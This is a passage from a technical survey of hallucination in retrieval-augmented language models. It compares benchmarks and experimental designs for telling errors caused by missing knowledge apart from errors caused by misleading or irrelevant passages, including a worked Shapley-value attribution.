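Each column uses different questions, so the gap between two columns doesn't measure the effect of adding passages. Cheng and colleagues also chose hard questions, keeping a memory question only if five open models had all failed it, and a search question only if Gemini 2.5 Flash had failed it without search. Every answer in the memory test appears in Wikipedia, which the models had probably read in training, so many of the errors may be failures of recall, as the WikiProfile results would suggest. The benchmark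 uses the supplied documents to test faithfulness and does not plant falsehoods in them.

HalluLens, by Bang and colleagues, makes a related distinction between kinds of error in answers from memory. One task generates 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia for each test, with equal numbers from pages at ten levels of difficulty. The team assumes that the pages were in the training data, so it attributes wrong answers to the model's handling of material it has seen. Another task asks about things that don't exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*, so any description the model gives is invented. For errors in using a passage, HalluLens relies on existing tests.

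The published scores are for models from 2024, but they show the same trade-off between errors and refusals:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused a Wikipedia question** | 4% | 57% |
| **Wrong when it did answer** | 45% | 27% |
| **Accepted a nonexistent thing as real** | 42% | 7% |

The label on the nonexistent things is sound, because no model can have learned true facts about them. The label on the Wikipedia questions is weaker, because a model can train on a page without learning a particular fact from it, and the benchmark doesn't test whether the model learned the fact.

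### What each label can support

The table compares these datasets with three from earlier experiments. A label is "model-specific" if it depends on a test of what a particular model knows or on an answer that model wrote.

| Dataset | Source of the label | Model-specific? | Do passages mislead? | What the label can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NQ-Swap and DisentQA** | Automatic swap of the answer | No | Yes | Whether the answer matches the passage or the original fact; a context-induced error only after a closed-book test |
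| **DisentQA with WACK labels** | Five closed-book answers, then a comparison of ranks | Yes | Yes | A context-induced error, if the written answer confirms the ranks |
| **PRISM** | A language model's judgement of the question, with expert review | No | Not by design | A knowledge gap for fictional items; an assumption for most others |
| **HART** | A language model's judgement of the answer, with human correction | Yes | Apparently not | Which statement is false and what contradicts it, but not the cause |
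| **FACTS** | Separate sets of questions | No | Not by design | A model's general weakness in memory or in using text |
| **HalluLens memory tasks** | Wikipedia pages and invented names | No | No passages | A knowledge gap for invented names; possibly failed recall for Wikipedia |
| **WikiProfile** | Completion of the source text, and recall questions | Yes | No | A missing fact or a failure to recall it |
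| **AttriWiki** | Tests of recall, then edited passages | Yes | No | The source of an answer, but not the cause of an error |
| **FRANQ's long-answer dataset** | GPT-4o with web search, and student checks | Yes | Not by design | Truth and faithfulness, but not the cause |

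## Errors that missing knowledge and misleading context cause together

Some wrong answers occur only when the model lacks the relevant knowledge and the context is misleading. Suppose a model that never learned when Bob Marley's museum opened is given a page that says 1987. It would have answered 1986 if the page had been accurate, or if it had stored the correct date in its weights and therefore rejected the page's date. Naming only one cause would therefore give an incomplete explanation. Some of the six unresolved errors in the 100-question example may also have both causes.

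### Dividing the blame

Suppose an investigator could test a model on many such questions, with the fact known or unknown and the passage sound or misleading, and found these error rates (invented numbers):

| | Sound passage | Misleading passage |
|---|---|---|
| **Fact known** | 2% | 20% |
| **Fact unknown** | 10% | 80% |

Out of 100 questions with an unknown fact and a misleading passage, the model gets 80 wrong. Replacing the passages with sound ones would leave 10 errors, so it would prevent at least 70 of the 80. Giving the model the missing facts instead would leave 20 errors, so it would prevent at least 60. These two counts add up to at least 130, which is 50 more than the 80 errors. At least 50 errors must therefore be in both counts, and either change alone would prevent them.

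If an operator makes both repairs, the error rate falls by 78 points, from 80% to 2%. The credit for each repair depends on which comes first:

| Order of repair | Credit to the passages | Credit to the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Passages first** | 80 − 10 = 70 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| **Knowledge first** | 20 − 2 = 18 | 80 − 20 = 60 |
| **Average of both orders** | 44 | 34 |

The average is the Shapley value, which researchers also use to score single passages. Write $e_{um}$ for the error rate, where $u$ is 1 if the fact is unknown and $m$ is 1 if the passage misleads. The passages' share is then

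$$\phi_{\text{passage}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(e_{11} - e_{10}) + (e_{01} - e_{00})\big]$$

Averaging treats the two causes alike, and the shares add up to 78. But averaging is a convention, and the four error rates don't require it. An operator who can replace the passages but can't retrain the model has good reason to use the figure of 70 instead.

Another option is to report the overlap separately. Missing knowledge alone adds 8 points to the lowest error rate, and misleading passages alone add 18. The remaining 52 points ($80 - 10 - 20 + 2$) appear only when both causes are present. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) suggests a similar measure, the Harsanyi dividend, for the joint effect of sentences in a context. The Shapley average instead splits the 52 points equally between the two causes.

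Whether knowledge seems to protect the model also depends on whether the increase in errors is measured as a difference or a ratio. A misleading passage raises the error rate by 70 percentage points when the model doesn't know the fact and by only 18 when it does. But it multiplies the error rate by 8 in the first case and by 10 in the second.

### When memory and passage share a falsehood

Now suppose that the weights and the page both give 1987, and that the model follows the page whenever there is one:

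| | No page | Page gives 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights hold 1986** | 1986 | 1987 |
| **Weights hold 1987** | 1987 | 1987 |

Removing only the page leaves the answer at 1987 because that wrong date is also in the model's memory, and correcting only the memory fails because the date is still on the page. The answer becomes correct only after both repairs, so if they are made one at a time, the second gets credit for the whole improvement, whichever repair it is.

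The Shapley average does not show this difference. When an error strictly needs both causes, the model is always wrong if the fact is unknown and the passage misleads, and never wrong otherwise. Each cause then gets 50 points. Each also gets 50 in the shared-falsehood case, even though preventing that error takes two repairs instead of one. The overlap distinguishes the two cases because it is +100 points when the error needs both causes and −100 in the shared-falsehood case.

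A test that compares the model's answers with and without the page would classify the shared falsehood as a knowledge-gap error, because the same wrong answer appears both times. Changing the date on the page would show whether the model was copying it. Replacing the page with an accurate one might correct the answer, although removing the page does not.

A model's memory and its retrieved context are likely to share a falsehood wherever a mistake has spread across the web, since training data and search results draw on many of the same pages. Retrieving more pages may not fix the error. The 2024 paper *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* found a strong confirmation bias in models when part of the evidence agreed with their memory and part contradicted it. A model that has learned the wrong year for an event might then follow a page that repeats that year over a page that gives the right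 one. This finding concerns mixed evidence in general, so it supports the prediction only indirectly.

### Weak beliefs and false passages

Experiments rarely fill in all four cells of the first table, but several provide evidence on whether knowing the answer makes a model less likely to be misled by a bad passage. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and place names. The models answered without a passage and then with one containing an altered answer. The researchers multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, shifted years by up to a century, and replaced names with similar or absurd ones.

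The team found that the models that reveal token probabilities adopted the passage's answer more often when they had assigned a lower probability to the answer they gave without a passage. The fitted lines had slopes from −0.1 to −0.45, depending on the subject, so a 10-point rise in the probability of the model's own answer went with a fall in adoption of 1 to 4.5 points.

Even on the steepest line, going from no confidence to full confidence lowers adoption by only 45 points. When a model's own answer was right and the passage was wrong, adoption ranged from 31% for Claude Opus to 63% for GPT-3.5. (The Wu and colleagues who built PRISM, a different team, also interpret their attention maps as showing that misleading text can dominate when knowledge is missing or not recalled.)

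The slopes do not measure only the effect of knowledge, because a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. They also depend on the instructions. The model adopted the passage's answer less often, and its confidence had a larger effect on whether it did, when the prompt encouraged it to use its own judgement than when the prompt required it to rely strictly on the passage.

Misleading passages also cause errors in newer models on questions they seem able to answer. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 959 multiple-choice questions and analysed those that each model answered correctly without a passage. When given a false passage, the models switched to the planted wrong answer in 75.4% of cases. They did so in 29.3% of cases when the passage was true but about the wrong year, place or subject, such as one giving California's minimum wage in 2016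 when the question asked about 2015.

Some of those "known" answers were probably lucky guesses, which a passage can easily overturn, because Wang and colleagues required only one correct choice from five options. The error rate for known facts with misleading passages also varies with the rest of the prompt. When the prompt also contained an accurate passage, models chose the planted answer in 38.1% of cases if the false passage came first and in 3.9% if it came second.

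*MisleadQA* leaves out the questions that a model got wrong on its own, so its main results can't show how much more harm the same passages do when the model doesn't know the fact. *HealthContradict* (2025) has a similar gap. One of its measures counts wrong answers that persist despite a correct passage, and the other counts right answers that an incorrect passage overturns, but neither covers cases where a model lacks the answer and then reads a false one.

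### Irrelevant passages on easy and hard tasks

Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, tested irrelevant passages instead of false ones. They converted existing datasets into multiple-choice questions and gave Llama 3.1 8B ten retrieved documents for each. They then added ten irrelevant documents chosen at random. With a basic retrieval system, the percentages of right answers were:

| Task | No documents | Ten retrieved | Ten irrelevant ones added |
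|---|---|---|---|
| **Completing Python code (ODEX)** | 88 | 86 | 85 |
| **Checking claims in conversations (DialFact)** | 47 | 72 | 47 |
| **Describing code changes (LCA)** | 21 | 76 | 22 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that irrelevant text does less harm when the model already has strong knowledge. Their results fit that conclusion, but they also fit a simpler explanation. Retrieval had not improved the Python score, so there was no gain to undo. On the other two tasks, the irrelevant documents cancelled the gain from retrieval, but the model still scored about as well as it did without documents.

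The three tasks also differ in much more than the model's knowledge. LCA's documents, for example, average about 259,000 characters. At least one retrieval system in the study cuts the combined text to 4,000 tokens, so irrelevant documents may have pushed useful ones out of the prompt.

*URAG* also divides the questions by whether Llama could answer them on its own. With ordinary retrieved documents, the basic system correctly answered 65–96% of the "known" questions, depending on the task, and 14–77% of the others. It scored higher on the known questions in seven of the eight tasks. *URAG* doesn't report this split for prompts with irrelevant documents, which would have tested more directly how missing knowledge and misleading context interact.

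### Do better-informed models resist better?

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, compared models instead of tasks. They turned questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, into short reference articles that state the right answer. Claude 3 Haiku then corrupted each article in 12 ways. In "factual corruption" the article gives a wrong answer instead of the right one, and in "contradiction" it gives both. Five models answered 700 questions, with up to five retrieved articles each. The table shows the percentages of right answers, averaged over three levels of severity for the corrupted articles:

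| | No articles | Accurate articles | Factual corruption | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 42.1 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 89.2 |
| **DeepSeek R1** | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 65.0 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 31.7 |

Qwen answered more questions correctly than Opus without articles, but false articles misled it far more often. With false articles, Qwen lost at least 64% of the answers it had given correctly without articles ($53.2 / 83.1$). This minimum assumes that Qwen could answer alone every question it got right with a false article. The same calculation gives a minimum of 5% for Opus. Opus was more accurate with contradictory articles than with none, so it often picked the right answer from an article that contained both that answer and a false one.

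Among the five models tested, overall knowledge is a poor predictor of how well a model resists misleading context. This is consistent with *ClashEval*, because a model that resists badly overall may still resist better on the facts it knows best. Yang and colleagues also note that one Claude model wrote all the corruptions and that two of the five models belong to the same family, which may have affected the comparison.

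Havaldar and Santus (2026), in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, also tested whether knowledge of a stock market helps models resist misleading passages about its companies. They asked six models about some 2,100 listed companies and measured each model's knowledge of a market by its accuracy without passages. They made the misleading passages by inserting the right company's name into a description of another company. Models with stronger knowledge of a market sometimes resisted these passages better, but not consistently. Knowledge protected them more reliably against irrelevant text. Even with accurate passages, models remained more accurate on better-known markets, so knowledge may also help them use good passages.

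### Passages as reminders

The two-by-two table treats the model's knowledge and the passage as independent, but a passage can also affect what the model recalls. If a model answers wrongly without a passage and correctly with one, the passage may have supplied the fact or helped the model recall a fact it had already stored. Comparing answers with and without the passage can't distinguish between these two cases.

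In two *ClashEval* examples, a page with a false answer seems to have helped GPT-4o recall the correct one. Without a page, GPT-4o said that Tatiana Poutchek partnered Whitney Jones in the doubles at the 2007 Sunfeast Open, a tennis tournament. Wu and colleagues then supplied a page on which they had changed the correct name, Sandy Gumulya, to "Sandy Bubbleyumya", and GPT-4o answered "Sandy Gumulya". It also said that a man was born in Kharkiv, but after reading a page that gave his birthplace as "Simpsonsopolis", it named the correct city, Simferopol.

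In both cases, the model's wrong answer became correct when it was given a false page. The absurd name may have helped the model recall a stored fact, though the right name may also have remained elsewhere on the page. Two published examples are weak evidence of how often this happens.

In *Memory Makes the Difference* (2026), conversational agents that retrieve stored notes generally answered more accurately with related notes than from the model's own knowledge alone, even when the notes were of a type meant to distract. Irrelevant notes gave no clear improvement. Related text can help by narrowing down the plausible answers as well as by prompting recall, so this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from recall.

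To test whether a passage reminds a model of an answer it already knows, an investigator could delete the answer from an accurate passage and compare the model's response with its response to an unrelated passage of the same length. If the model produces a rare name only when given the related passage, the name probably came from its weights. Gekhman and colleagues used much the same design with facts from a model's own reasoning. Questions about invented people would provide a control, because no passage can remind a model of something it never learned.

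Reminders in the context also complicate the label "fact unknown". A model may fail to recall the museum's date on its own but recall it after reading a page about the museum's history. If that page also gives a false date, it may prompt both the right answer and the wrong one. A closed-book test alone can't place such a question in the right row, because it doesn't show whether the model never encoded the date or only failed to recall it.

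### Changing what the model knows

*ClashEval*, *URAG* and *RAGSTRESS* compare different questions, tasks or models, which can differ in many ways besides knowledge. A more direct experiment would change one stored fact and keep the question and the passage the same. There are three main ways to attempt this:

| Method | What the experimenter does | Result that would suggest knowledge matters |
|---|---|---|
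| **Fine-tuning** | Trains a model that doesn't know the date on sentences that give 1986 | The model stops accepting the page's 1987 |
| **Editing** | Changes selected weights so that the model's stored year becomes 1986 | The same |
| **Unlearning** | Trains a model that knows the date to stop producing it | The model starts accepting the page's 1987 |

A positive result would show that the intervention changed the answer, but not necessarily that the fact itself did, because training can also change how much a model relies on passages. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to make better use of its own knowledge when passages are wrong. On questions the model could already answer without a passage, training raised its accuracy with wrong passages from 20–32% to 66–90% across three test sets. Since the model already had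 enough knowledge to answer these questions, training mainly improved how it chose between that knowledge and the passage.

The experimenter therefore needs a second copy of the model, trained for just as long on an unrelated fact. If both copies reject the page's date of 1987, teaching the first copy the correct date did not make the difference. The experimenter should also check that the first copy still follows accurate pages on other subjects.

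Successful fine-tuning doesn't prove that the fact was missing beforehand either. Training might improve the model's access to facts already in its weights, which is the subject of *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025). After unlearning, a model that no longer answers 1986 may have lost the fact or only stopped producing it, and WikiProfile's encoding test could help tell which.

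A negative result is also ambiguous. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) links a model's resistance to misleading context to how often a fact appeared in training and how consistently the sources stated it. A model that learned a date from a few fine-tuning sentences may therefore adopt a false date from a page, even if it would have kept a date it had seen thousands of times. The experimenter could vary the number and wording of the training sentences to see whether resistance grows.

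*Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) covers techniques that encode retrieved passages in a model's weights instead of adding them to the prompt. With these techniques, an experimenter could put a false page into the weights, the prompt, both or neither, and then check whether the error remains when one copy is removed.

An experimenter could estimate all four error rates for a single question by collecting enough repeated answers from each combination of two model versions and two page versions. The rates would show how far the two causes overlap, but not how to divide the overlap between them, because that division depends on which cause the experimenter chooses to repair first.
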